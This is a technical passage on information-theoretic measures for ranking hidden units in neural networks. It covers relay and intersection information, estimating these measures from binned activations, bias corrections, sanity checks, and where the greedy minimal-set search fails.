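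In the layer of five units from the previous section, with the output equal to the label, the first losses are therefore 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0 bits in I(O;Y_R) and 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 bits in I_R. An analyst looking for the least important unit would consider the two copies of A expendable under I(O;Y_R) and the pair that encodes B expendable under I_R.

If label and output differ, removing a unit can increase relay information. Suppose the hidden layer of the earlier network, O = L xor N, has one unit equal to L and one equal to N. With both units kept, I_R = I(L;O) = 0. Moving N to the removed set gives I_R = I(L;O|N) = 1 bit. This can also happen in a more accurate network. If N is 1 for only one input in ten, the network is right 90% of the time and I(L;O) = 0.531 bit. Removing N still raises I_R to 1 bit, a loss of −0.469 bit.

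In general, the loss in I_R from removing unit i is I(L;O;Y_i | Y_0), a three-way information, so it can be positive or negative. A negative loss can be informative because it points to a unit whose variation hides the link between label and output. But Hintze and Adami base their search on the rule that a smaller set of units never has more information than a larger set containing it, and a negative loss breaks this rule. The rule holds for I(O;Y_R) in every network, but for I_R it holds whenever label and output are identical and can fail otherwise.

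### Which quantity the paper describes

Hintze and Adami use the name I_R throughout the main text, but their equations and explanations describe more than one quantity. Their Equation 3 is the conditional form, I(L;O;Y_R | Y_0), whose losses depend on the removed units. They then define a unit's essentiality as the drop in I_R from removing that unit from the full set, and say that a redundant unit has zero essentiality. That is true of I(O;Y_R), but under Equation 3 the essentiality of either of two copies is 1 bit, the maximum.

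Their account of "encrypted information" has the same problem. In an encrypted set, removing any one unit leaves the others with no relay information. The exclusive-or pair behaves this way if the analyst measures what the kept unit carries, but under Equation 3 the first removal does not change I_R.

The appendix uses a different formula, I(O;Y_1,…,Y_n), which includes neither the label nor a removed set. It proves that removing the least informative unit first is safe when there is no redundancy. With three units, the loss from removing Y_3 is I(O;Y_3 | Y_1,Y_2), which is the leave-one-out score.

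Algorithm 1, the printed recipe for the search, matches neither form exactly. To test unit a, it takes a out of the kept set but conditions on the removed set as it was before a joined. (The algorithm does construct the enlarged removed set, and then makes no use of it in the calculation.) Unit a is thus in neither set during its own test, and the calculated value is

I_a = I(L;O|Y_0) − I(L;O|Y_−a)

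The first term is the same for every candidate in a given round. The second depends on all the units except a, including those already removed, so it never changes. Followed literally, the algorithm would therefore fix the order of the units in the first round. For a network that is always right, I(L;O|Y_−a) is the leave-one-out score of a in the full layer, so the algorithm would not account for the second of two copies becoming indispensable once the first is removed. It also selects the unit with the lowest I_a, which is the unit whose removal loses the most information, whereas the accompanying text describes keeping the set with the highest information. The journal version of the paper by Hintze and Adami has the same equation, algorithm and remark about redundant units.

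The differences affect how results are interpreted, so readers can't dismiss them as slips of notation. In an ordinary digit network, Hintze and Adami found units that relayed information but had low essentiality, and took this as a sign of redundancy. That conclusion follows if essentiality measures the information the kept units lose when a unit is removed. If essentiality follows Equation 3, a low value means that a unit shares little information with the label and output when read alone. A redundant unit would then score high, and the low scores would suggest that the units carry their information in combination. An analyst can find out which version a program for relay information computes by testing it on two copies and on an exclusive-or pair before using it on a real network.

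### Intersection information

Neuroscientists face the same problem of choosing a target when they look for the brain activity behind a decision. The stimulus corresponds to the label, the animal's neurons to the hidden units, and its choice to the output. Pica and colleagues wanted a non-negative measure of the information about the stimulus that also informs the choice. They call this quantity intersection information.

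Negative values arise when label and unit jointly determine the output in a way that neither does alone, as in the exclusive-or. Pica and colleagues avoid this by an optimisation. In the notation used here, they consider every joint distribution q of label, unit and output that agrees with the data on two pairs: how often each label occurs with each output, and how often each activation occurs with each output. Among these they take the largest three-way information,

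R_O = max over q of I_q(L;O;Y)

The result cannot be negative, because one of the permitted distributions makes the label and the unit independent among inputs with the same output. For that distribution, the three-way information reduces to I_q(L;Y), which is at least 0. R_O measures redundancy, the information about the output that the label and the unit both provide.

Redundancy about the output still isn't enough, because two independent variables can have some. Put L and N in place of the two units in the earlier "or" network, where each carries 0.311 bit about the output. The pairs (L,O) and (N,O) would look the same if L and N were always equal, so the optimisation can choose a distribution in which they are, and R_O comes to 0.311 bit. But N has no information about the label that it could relay. Pica and colleagues therefore calculate a second redundancy, R_L, by exchanging the roles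 of label and output, so that q must agree with the data on how often each label occurs with each activation. In this example R_L = 0. Intersection information is the smaller of the two:

I_II(L;Y;O) = min(R_O, R_L)

Pica and colleagues prove that intersection information never exceeds I(L;Y), I(O;Y) or I(L;O), and that adding another recorded feature never lowers it. Removing a unit therefore cannot raise it. In the network that errs on one input in ten, where N flips the answer, the pair of units has an intersection information of 0.531 bit. Removing N leaves it at 0.531 bit, and removing the unit equal to L reduces it to 0. When label and output are identical, intersection information equals I(O;Y_R), so removing the first of two identical copies loses 0 bits and removing the second loses 1 bit, as in the leave-one-out approach. An analyst could score a unit by how much intersection information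 drops when the rest of the layer is read without it. This requires a numerical optimisation over joint distributions for each set of units.

Pica and colleagues simulated a binary stimulus that influenced a choice through two parallel pathways, and measured the intersection information in one of them. This information fell when they added noise to the stimulus signal or to the choice, and rose when they increased that pathway's weight in the choice relative to the other's.

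The researchers then applied the measure to 299 neurons in the touch area of the brain in rats that were telling textures apart with their whiskers. The rats chose correctly only 76.9% of the time, and their errors helped to separate information about the stimulus from information about the choice. The researchers also compared each neuron's firing rate with the precise timing of its spikes.

| Average information | Spike timing | Firing rate |
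|---|---|---|
| About the texture | 0.009 bit | 0.0085 bit |
| About the choice | 0.016 bit | 0.003 bit |
| Intersection | 0.007 bit | 0.003 bit |

Spike timing and firing rate carry almost the same amount of information about the texture. Timing carries five times as much information about the choice, but much of that has no connection with the texture, since intersection information cannot exceed the 0.009 bit that timing carries about the texture. Timing carries a little over twice as much intersection information as rate does. About 80% of the texture information in spike timing also informed the choice, compared with about 30% for firing rate.

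In a second dataset, mice had to turn towards the side a sound came from. Pica and colleagues compared the auditory cortex, which receives sounds, with the posterior parietal cortex, which links the senses to movement. Ranking by stimulus information tends to favour sensory areas and ranking by choice information favours areas that control movement, so both can overlook an area that converts sensory input into movement. Neurons in the parietal cortex had more intersection information on average, 0.0036 bit compared with 0.0023 bit in the auditory cortex. This was 73% of stimulus information in the parietal cortex and 24% in the auditory cortex, with error margins of 24 and 11 percentage points.

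Like the other scores calculated from recordings alone, intersection information can't show whether a unit affects the output. If one unit relays information to the output and another has the same activity but no effect on the output, both get exactly the same value. Pica and colleagues propose combining the measure with experiments that alter neural activity directly, for example by optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off.

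## Estimating the scores from recorded activations

In the examples so far, the probabilities were known in advance. For a trained network, an analyst has to estimate them from a finite set of images, in five steps:

1. Run the network on images that training did not use, and record the output and every unit's activation for each image.
2. Sort each unit's activations into a few bins, usually two, so that each image gives the layer a pattern of 0s and 1s.
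3. Count how often each pattern occurs, with and without unit i, and with and without the output.
4. Calculate an entropy from each set of counts, taking shares of images as probabilities.
5. Combine the four entropies:

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) = H(O,Y_−i) − H(Y_−i) − H(O,Y) + H(Y)

Here Y is the pattern of the whole layer. Suppose 1,000 images fall equally into the four patterns of the two units in the "or" network. Then H(O,Y_2) is 1.5 bits, H(Y_2) is 1 bit, and H(O,Y) and H(Y) are both 2 bits. The score of Y_1 is 1.5 − 1 − 2 + 2 = 0.5 bit, as before. The program stores only the patterns that occur, at most one per image, so a wide layer doesn't exhaust the computer's memory.

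Images held out of training show how the network behaves on new data, but a larger set makes the counts more reliable. Amjad and colleagues held back a fifth of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and computed their measures on those 12,000. Hintze and Adami used all 60,000.

### Why exact activations give no ranking

Binning discards information, but without it the scores can't distinguish one unit from another, because two different images almost never produce exactly the same weighted sum in a hidden unit. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) states that, with infinite precision, activations are distinct with probability one in networks with invertible activation functions and random starting weights. A single exact activation then identifies the image, and the image determines the output. Every unit therefore has single-unit information H(O) and, in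 a layer of two or more units, a leave-one-out score of 0. The same is true in an untrained network.

The problem is worse for information about the input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld and colleagues, 2018) considers deterministic networks whose activation functions always increase, such as the hyperbolic tangent. In these networks, the information a hidden layer carries about the input is infinite if the input is continuous, because a real number has infinitely many digits, and constant if the input is discrete. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums without setting them to zero. With n equally likely images, the constant is log n for almost all weights. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also attributes this point to Saxe and colleagues,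 who criticised information-based accounts of deep learning in 2018.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out that information about the class is always finite because the number of classes is finite. Scores computed from exact activations are therefore finite, but they are useless for ranking units.

Binning has much the same effect as adding noise only during the analysis. The network still uses the detail that the bins discard, and *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) warns that the data processing inequality no longer holds for the binned values. Suppose a unit returns 0.6 for one class and 0.9 for another, and the bin boundary is at 0. Both values fall into the same bin, so the binned unit carries no information about the class. A unit in the next layer can subtract 0.75 and multiply by 10, which puts the two classes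 on opposite sides of 0. The binned information then rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the network has only shifted and rescaled the values.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead proposed networks in which noise is part of the computation. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the mutual information between activations and input is finite when the network multiplies each activation by a random factor averaging 1, a technique called continuous dropout. The proof covers hyperbolic tangent and sigmoid units, and earlier work covered ReLU units, which return 0 for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged. Networks that compute with low-precision numbers also avoid the problem, because their activations have few possible values. But an analyst who adds noise to a trained deterministic network has to choose the noise level, which affects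 the scores just as bin width does.

### Choosing the bins

With two bins, we only need to choose the boundary between them. A median split puts half the images in each bin, so every unit has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Hintze and Adami used this rule in earlier work but dropped it because they found the assumption of maximum entropy wrong for most units. They now use k-means clustering with two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each activation to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The bins can then hold different numbers of images, which they think better reflects how often a unit is in each state.

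Amjad and colleagues used fixed thresholds of 0.5 for sigmoid units, whose activations range from 0 to 1, and 0 for ReLU units. Zero is a natural boundary for ReLU units because their on-off pattern determines which linear function the network applies to an input, a fact that *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses. The two states therefore come from the network itself, although a unit's activation still varies while it is on.

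The choice of rule can change a score severalfold. Suppose a unit's activation is high for 7s, which make up one image in ten, and low for all other digits, with small variations unrelated to the digit. The table gives the single-unit information about the output of a perfect network for two versions of this unit.

| Boundary | Levels near −0.8 and 0.8 | Levels near 0.3 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.108 bit | 0.108 bit |
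| Two-cluster k-means | 0.469 bit | 0.469 bit |
| Fixed at 0 | 0.469 bit | 0 |

The median falls among the other digits, so the upper bin holds all the 7s and four-ninths of the other digits. The fixed threshold misses the second version. But k-means always finds two clusters, even in a unit whose activation only varies between 0.98 and 1.00. If the next layer hardly responds to such a small difference, a fixed threshold is the better choice.

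Amjad and colleagues found that using more bins made little difference to their rankings, and switching off the lowest-ranked units in turn gave similar accuracy curves. The number of bins mattered more for one measure, Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which compares a unit's activations for each class with its activations overall and takes the largest difference. In sigmoid networks trained on pictures of clothing, this measure rose from the first hidden layer to the second when they used four or eight bins, but the rise did not appear with two. The order of units within each layer still changed little.

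This finding applies to units scored one at a time. In a leave-one-out score, extra bins multiply the number of possible joint patterns. Twenty units have about a million possible patterns with two bins each, and about a trillion with four. Estimates for whole layers also depend more on the choice of bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared binning rules on the same network and found that bins adapted to the distribution of activity gave markedly different estimates from non-adaptive bins.

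### Too many patterns for the data

Twenty binary units have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible patterns, more than 17 for each of the 60,000 images. Counted entropies are then too low on average, because a small sample makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is. Hintze and Adami cite a formula by Basharin (1959) for the size of this error. In bits, the average shortfall is approximately

ΔH = (M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

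where M is the number of patterns that can occur and N the number of images. If all the patterns were possible, this would give 1,048,575 / 83,178 = 12.6 bits. The formula is only accurate when the result is small, so 12.6 bits is a warning and not a usable correction. A counted entropy can never exceed log N, which is 15.87 bits here, so if all patterns were equally likely, the count would miss at least 4.13 of the true 20 bits.

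In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) show this ceiling with artificial data. They drew 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent bits, for which the true entropy is known. The counted entropy began to fall below the true value at seven or eight bits, then levelled off at log N. Based on a theoretical result, they suggest that 10,000 samples are enough for about ten binary units. Their condition is roughly k²/(log k)² samples for k possible patterns, or about 2.7 billion images for 20 units. A layer that produces few of its possible patterns needs far fewer images.

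A leave-one-out score combines four entropies, so their errors partly cancel. Suppose unit i is a coin flip unrelated to everything else, the other units have K patterns, and all ten outputs occur with each pattern. Applying Basharin's formula to the four entropies gives an average error of

(20K + K − 10K − 2K) / (2N ln 2) = 9K / (2N ln 2)

The true score is 0 and the error is positive, so the useless unit appears to carry information. With 10,000 images and four other units, K is 16 and the error is 0.01 bit. With nine other units, K is 512 and the formula gives 0.33 bit, but it is a rough guide at best here because there is only about one image per combination.

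As the layer grows further, the error reverses. Suppose every pattern of the other units occurs exactly once. Then all four entropies in the score equal log N, and the result is

log N − log N − log N + log N = 0

The estimated score is zero for every unit whose removal leaves all the patterns distinct, even if the unit's true score is 1 bit. The grouping method also gives zero, because the output cannot vary within a group of one image. The counted information in the whole layer is H(O) + log N − log N = H(O), the highest possible value, whatever the network has learned. An analyst could conclude that the layer is full of redundant units, but the data provide no evidence about redundancy.

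Groups of two images can inflate the score instead. If the two images differ in both their output and the state of unit i, the unit appears to predict the output perfectly within the group, and the group scores a full bit. This happens in 45% of groups of two when the unit's state is a coin flip and each image's output is drawn independently from ten equally likely values. With too few images, the score therefore mixes zeros from single images with inflated values from small groups. For a binary unit, the counted score in bits cannot exceed the proportion of images that have the same pattern of the other units as at least one other image. If 90% of the images have a pattern that no other image has, no binary unit can score above 0.1 bit.

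The relay information I(L;O|Y_0) runs into this problem later, because it conditions only on the removed units. With one binary unit removed, there are at most 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 combinations of unit state, label and output. When most of the layer has been removed, patterns of the removed units' states begin to occur only once, and the relay information estimated from counts falls to 0 whether or not the kept units relay anything.

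### Hintze and Adami's defence

Hintze and Adami acknowledge that 60,000 images cannot cover 2^20 patterns but argue that a trained network uses only a few of them. They measured the entropy of their hidden layer at 3.319 bits and converted it to an effective number of states, 2^3.319 = 9.98. With M = 9.98, Basharin's formula gives an error of 0.0001 bit.

If the figure is correct, the layer has roughly one pattern per digit. Removing a unit then loses information only if two digits' patterns differ in that unit alone. Such a unit would score about 0.2 bit, because the two digits it separates make up a fifth of the images. All other units would score 0. The pattern for each digit would also be almost the same on every image. If each of the 20 units independently departed from its usual state for a digit on just 1% of images, the entropy would rise by 1.6 bits, to about 4.9 bits.

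A collapse like this is possible. Nothnagel and Geiger trained networks whose hidden units return only 0 or 1. In one network trained on digits, with layers of 20 such units, the entropy settled just above log 10. But that network's units were binary throughout training, while Hintze and Adami trained a network with continuous units and binned its activations afterward.

Even a correct entropy of 3.319 bits doesn't establish that there are only ten patterns. Suppose 48,400 images share one pattern and each of the other 11,600 has its own. The counted entropy is still 3.319 bits and the effective number of states is 9.98, but 11,601 patterns occur. Basharin's formula then gives an error of at least 0.14 bit, more than a thousand times the earlier figure. A digit network is unlikely to produce a distribution this extreme, but the conversion fails here because entropy weights each pattern by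 how often it occurs. A rare pattern therefore adds little to the entropy, but it adds as much to M as a common one.

The leave-one-out scores also depend mainly on the rare patterns, because in an accurate network, images with a common pattern nearly always get the same output and so contribute little. The unusual images that contribute most are also the most likely to have a pattern that no other recorded image shares.

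As further evidence, Hintze and Adami report that the unbinned activations form about ten clusters, matching the ten digits. However, images in the same cluster can fall on different sides of a unit's bin boundary and so have different binary patterns. The number of patterns that occur and the proportion that occur only once, both available from the count table, would be more direct evidence.

### Bias corrections and merged patterns

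The simplest correction, Miller-Madow, adds Basharin's shortfall back to each entropy, using the number of patterns observed as M. It works when most patterns occur several times. When every pattern occurs once, all four entropies receive the same correction, so the corrections cancel and the score remains 0. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* compares Miller-Madow with three other standard corrections and concludes that none of them makes estimates from such data reliable.

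The paper's own remedy is to merge on-off patterns for which the network applies nearly the same linear function to its input. Merging can only lower the true information, so the result is conservative, provided that the merged patterns occur often enough. But the method merges two patterns only if they have the same active units in the layer under study. In the first hidden layer, patterns that meet this condition are already identical, so the method merges nothing there and doesn't help with a network that has only one hidden layer.

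### Estimates from classifiers

A classifier can find regularities across patterns that a count treats as unrelated. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, trained support vector machines, a type of classifier, to predict a binary variable from the activations of some units. If the variable is balanced and the classifier has accuracy a on new data, Fano's inequality gives

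information ≥ 1 − h(1 − a)

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. They then subtracted two such values to obtain conditional information. With an accuracy of 95% for the whole layer and 90% without unit i, the score would be 0.714 − 0.531 = 0.183 bit.

Both values are lower bounds, but their difference is not a bound in either direction. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in confidence. Suppose the other units make one answer 70% likely, and unit i splits these cases into two equal groups where that answer is 60% and 80% likely. The best guess is the same in both groups, so accuracy doesn't improve, even though the unit adds 0.035 bits of information. The log-loss of a refitted predictor, described earlier, reflects this gain and works as easily for ten classes as for two.

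Classifiers can use continuous activations without binning, but exact activations are still a problem. A sufficiently powerful classifier could recover the output from almost any remaining unit, so every score would fall to zero. A limited classifier gives useful scores because it can't distinguish activations that differ only in the last decimal places. Its limits serve the same purpose as the bin width, and the score measures information that this kind of classifier can use.

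### Gaussian formulas

If all the variables follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, there is no need to count patterns at all. For an output with a single numerical value, the score is

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) = −½ log(1 − r²)

where r is the partial correlation between unit and output, their correlation after removing what the other units predict linearly. For 20 units, the covariance matrix has only 210 distinct entries, and a few thousand images are enough to estimate them. Venkatesh and colleagues also turned to a fast estimator based on correlations for their largest network, with five hidden layers of six units.

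In a deterministic network the formula can give infinity. The value that an output unit receives, before its activation function, is an exact weighted sum of the hidden activations, so r is 1 or −1 for every unit with a nonzero weight and some variation of its own. Adding noise of variance s² to the output value gives a finite score:

½ log(1 + w_i² v_i / s²)

Here w_i is the weight from unit i to the output, and v_i is the part of the variance in the unit's activation that the other units don't explain. Changing the noise level changes the scores but not their order, which depends only on w_i² v_i. This makes the formula useful for ranking, but it assumes Gaussian activations, and hidden activations are often far from Gaussian. For example, the activations of hyperbolic tangent units tend to cluster near −1 and 1. When the output is the exclusive or of two independent fair bits, every correlation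 is zero, so the formula misses all of the information.

### Nearest-neighbour and graph estimates

Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between activation patterns. For example, given an image with output 7, the estimator finds its third-nearest neighbour among the other images with output 7. It then counts how many images, whatever their output, are at least as close to the original image as that neighbour. If nearly all of them have output 7, the activations carry much information about the output. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses an estimator of this type, with the third neighbour, as one of its baselines.

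The nearest-neighbour method assumes that images close together in activation space have similar probabilities of each output. It doesn't require bins, but it does require choosing a distance measure and the number of neighbours. In a layer of 20 units, leaving out one unit hardly changes most distances, so a leave-one-out score is a small difference between two similar estimates, each with its own error.

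*MINT* (Ganesh, Corso and Sekeh, 2020) uses a graph to avoid estimating probability densities. It measures how strongly a unit depends on a unit in the next layer, given all the other units in its own layer. The algorithm splits the recorded samples in two and rearranges one half so that the two units are independent given the others. It then connects all the points with the shortest possible network of links. If few links run between the halves, the rearrangement changed the data noticeably, so the dependence is strong.

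The result is a dependence score from 0 to 1, not a number of bits, so it does not obey the chain rule for mutual information. Ganesh and colleagues score units in groups to reduce computation in wide layers. In a digit-classification network, they could delete more weights while keeping accuracy above 98.5% when they used more samples per class. They attribute this to better estimates.

### Neural estimators

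Neural estimators train a second network to measure the information. A well-known one, MINE, learns to tell real pairs of values from pairs drawn at random from different inputs. The better it can do this, the more information the two variables share. *HiMaCon* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, obtains conditional information from four MINE estimates. In the notation used here,

I(O;Y_i | Y_−i) = I(O;Y_i) + I(O,Y_i;Y_−i) − I(O;Y_−i) − I(Y_i;Y_−i)

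The identity is exact, but each of the four estimates has its own error. Subtracting I(O;Y_−i) from I(O;Y_1,…,Y_n) requires only two.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) finds that neural estimators become reliable when a few hidden dimensions account for the dependence between the variables. On artificial data of this kind, the paper's method worked with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples. The method includes consistency checks, a bias correction and confidence intervals. The condition seems plausible for a layer that separates ten digits, but ranking the units requires measuring small differences between large quantities. If a layer carries 3.2 bits and each estimate is off by 0.05 bit, the estimates are too inaccurate to measure scores of 0.02 bit.

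Other recent proposals include *MIST* (2025), which trains an estimator by supervised learning, and *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025), which uses copulas. Copulas are functions that describe the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions. Counting is simpler for a layer of up to about ten binary units and 10,000 or more images, and it lets the analyst trace every score back to the images behind it.

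### Checks before using a ranking

The first check uses only the count table. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* recommends reporting the ratio of occupied patterns to images and the share of occupied patterns that contain a single image. For leave-one-out scores, both figures should be based on the patterns of the units other than the one being scored. If the ratio is close to 1, the scores are meaningless, even if the ranking looks plausible.

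Shuffling the outputs among the images destroys any real connection between the layer and the output, so the true information is zero and any nonzero estimate is error. If the estimate for the whole layer stays near H(O) after shuffling, the patterns are too sparse. To test a single unit, it is better to shuffle its states only among images with the same pattern of the other units. Unlike a full shuffle, this preserves the relation between those units and the output. If a unit's real score is no higher than most of its shuffled scores, the test gives no evidence that the unit contributes. Images with a unique pattern of the other units have no others to swap states with, so this test also fails when nearly every pattern occurs only once.

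Split-half agreement shows how much of the ranking is due to chance. The analyst randomly splits the images in half, ranks the units on each half, and compares the two rankings, for example with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Low agreement means the order is mostly noise. If agreement is high, noise is ruled out as the main explanation, but the ranking may still have a bias that affects both halves equally, such as one caused by a badly placed bin boundary.

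Finally, the analyst can repeat the calculation on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the images. When sampling is adequate, the bias is proportional to 1/N, so doubling the number of images halves it. Doubling the score from all the images and subtracting the score from half of them then cancels most of the bias. For the coin-flip unit with four other units, the expected scores are 0.021 bit from 5,000 images and 0.010 bit from 10,000, and the formula returns approximately the true value of 0. If scores keep changing in other ways as images are added, the analyst needs more data. Scores of exactly 0 at every sample size can result from patterns that never repeat, so the analyst should also check the share of single-image patterns before concluding that the scores have converged.

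## Removing units one at a time to find a minimal set

After scoring every unit, an analyst may want to find a small set of units that preserves all of the layer's information about the output. Deleting every unit with a leave-one-out score of zero at once can lose some of that information, because the scores can change after the first deletion. In the earlier five-unit layer, where Y_1 and Y_2 both equal A, Y_3 and Y_4 together give B, and Y_5 is unrelated, this method would delete both copies of A.

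The same difficulty arises in experiments that switch units off. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a 24-component test system with three redundant pairs. Switching off one member of a pair has little effect, but switching off both removes their function.

One round of scores is enough if every combination of feature values has a positive probability. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, call a feature strongly relevant if leaving it out changes the class probabilities given the other features. For a hidden unit, this means a leave-one-out score above zero. Under the condition above, the strongly relevant features are exactly the smallest set that preserves the class probabilities. Copied units break this condition, and so do probabilities estimated by counting patterns in a wide layer, because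 60,000 images can fill at most 5.7% of the possible patterns of 20 binary units.

### The greedy procedure

Hintze and Adami rescore the remaining units after every removal. Their "shrinking subset aggregation algorithm" is greedy, which means that it takes the best single step available each time and never goes back on it. It works as follows:

1. Put all the units in the kept set and leave the removed set empty.
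2. For each unit in the kept set, calculate how much information the set would have without that unit.
3. Find the unit whose absence leaves the most information, and move it permanently to the removed set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller kept set until no units remain.

Step 3 of the printed algorithm has the opposite rule, selecting the unit with the minimum I_a, the information left without unit a. Sardar and colleagues, who later used the algorithm, remove the unit that has the least effect on relay information, as in the steps above. A program should therefore select the unit with the maximum I_a, which is the one whose removal loses the least information. In the paper's text, the procedure stops when one unit is left, but the printed loop continues until the kept set is empty.

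From here on, the information of a kept set means I(O;Y_R). Under this definition of relay information, removing a redundant unit loses no information.

For a layer of 20 units, the first round tests 20 removals, the second tests 19, and so on down to 1, for a total of 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 sets. An exhaustive search has to score all 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets of units. On a desktop computer, Hintze and Adami's greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, and their exhaustive search took about 24 hours.

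### Adding up the losses

The loss from each removal is the information of the kept set just before it minus the information just after it. Ranking units by these losses fails when units are informative only together. In an exclusive-or pair, the first removal loses 1 bit and the second loses nothing, so one unit would score 1 and the other 0, although they have identical roles. If the output is 1 when an odd number of five units are on, the first one removed would score 1 bit and the other four 0.

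To correct this, Hintze and Adami give each unit the sum of all the losses up to and including its own removal:

I_A(n) = ΔI(1) + ΔI(2) + … + ΔI(n)

Here n is a position in the order of removal, and ΔI(n) is the loss at the nth removal. This is the aggregated relay information, which serves as the measure of a unit's importance. In the five-unit example, every unit now scores 1 bit.

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so

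I_A(n) = I(O;whole layer) − I(O;units still kept after removal n)

The aggregated score of unit n is the information lost by removing n together with every unit removed before it. The score never decreases from one removal to the next, and the last unit's score always equals the information of the entire layer. A unit unrelated to the output and to the other units still scores 0, because removing it loses no information in any round, so it is removed before any unit whose removal loses information.

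Summing the losses also gives different scores to units that deserve equal ones. Suppose three units each carry a separate fair bit of a three-bit output. Each removal loses 1 bit, so the running sums are 1, 2 and 3 bits, even though the units differ only in the order in which the program removed them. The individual losses would score these units correctly, although they fail for the exclusive or.

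Hintze and Adami report a second quantity, essentiality, which is the loss from removing one unit alone. In their methods section they remove the unit from the full layer, which gives the leave-one-out score, but in their results section they remove it from the minimal set, the units that remain after the redundant ones are removed. The two definitions give different values for any unit that has a copy.

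The five-unit layer shows how much the scores can depend on how ties are broken. One permitted order of removal is Y_5, Y_1, Y_2, Y_3, Y_4. The first two removals lose no information. Removing any one of the three remaining units would then lose 1 bit. Removing Y_2 brings the total loss to 1 bit, removing Y_3 brings it to 2, and removing Y_4 adds nothing. But the program could equally well have removed Y_3 in the third round. Y_4 adds no information without Y_3, so it would go next with no further loss, and Y_2 would go last.

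| Unit | Sum when Y_2 goes third | Sum when Y_2 goes last | Essentiality in the full layer | Essentiality in the set Y_2, Y_3, Y_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y_1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not in the set |
| Y_2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
| Y_3 | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Y_4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Y_5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not in the set |

Y_2 ranks below Y_3 and Y_4 in one run and above them in the other. A program that breaks ties at random will rank Y_2 highest two times out of three, because removing either of two of the three candidates in the third round gives that result. The program could also have removed Y_2 instead of Y_1 at the start, and Y_2 would then score 0. Both runs in the table find the same minimal set, so its membership is more trustworthy than the ranking within it, although the choice between Y_1 and Y_2 is still arbitrary.

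### The proof of non-deceptive removal

Hintze and Adami's appendix defends the greedy search with a proof about three units. Write Δ_1, Δ_2 and Δ_3 for the losses from removing each unit alone, and Δ_12 for the loss from removing Y_1 and Y_2 together. Suppose Y_3 is the cheapest, so that Δ_3 is smaller than both Δ_1 and Δ_2. Its removal would be deceptive if removing the other two units together lost even less. The proof rules this out in four steps:

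1. With Y_1 and Y_2 gone, only Y_3 remains, so Δ_12 = I(O;Y_1,Y_2 | Y_3).
2. By the chain rule, this equals I(O;Y_2 | Y_3) + I(O;Y_1 | Y_2,Y_3), and the second term is Δ_1.
3. The first term cannot be negative, so Δ_12 ≥ Δ_1.
4. Δ_1 is larger than Δ_3 by assumption, so Δ_12 > Δ_3.

The argument extends to larger groups. Hintze and Adami conclude that removing a group loses at least as much information as removing the member with the smallest individual loss. The proof supports the stronger conclusion that removing a group loses at least as much information as removing any one of its members, because exchanging Y_1 and Y_2 also gives Δ_12 ≥ Δ_2.

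They present the result as valid when units do not carry redundant information, but no step of the proof uses that premise. The proof relies on the chain rule and the non-negativity of conditional information, which also hold when units are copies of each other. If Y_1 and Y_2 are copies, removing one loses no information but removing both may lose a great deal, which is consistent with the proof.

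The weakness is that the proof compares removing two units with removing one. Finding the best single unit of three requires removing two, so the relevant comparison is between Δ_12, Δ_13 and Δ_23, which the proof does not address. Hintze and Adami nevertheless reason that the algorithm should be able to find the most informative set of every size, because smaller sets have less information than the larger sets containing them. That would follow only if the best sets were nested, each one contained in the next larger one.

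### A layer whose best sets are not nested

Let the output consist of four independent parts, O = (A,B,C,D), with entropies of 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.1 bits. A and B are fair bits, while C and D are bits that almost always have the same value. The layer has three units with several states each:

- Y_1 gives A and C.
- Y_2 gives B.
- Y_3 gives D, together with a code that has three values: one for A = 0 and B = 0, one for A = 0 and B = 1, and one for A = 1.

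The code always determines A and determines B half the time, so it carries 1.5 bits of information. No unit is a copy of another. The whole layer carries 2.4 bits.

Removing Y_1 loses C, which is 0.3 bit of information. Removing Y_2 leaves B unknown whenever A = 1, which loses 0.5 bit. Removing Y_3 loses only D, which is 0.1 bit, so the greedy procedure removes Y_3 first. Of the two remaining units, Y_1 carries 1.3 bits and Y_2 carries 1 bit, so the procedure removes Y_2 next and keeps Y_1. But Y_3 alone carries 1.6 bits, so the procedure ranks the most informative single unit in the layer last, with an aggregated score of 0.1 bit.

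There were no ties to break. Every unit had a positive leave-one-out score, so none was redundant in Hintze and Adami's sense. Removing Y_3 lost little information because most of what it provided was also available from Y_1 and Y_2 together.

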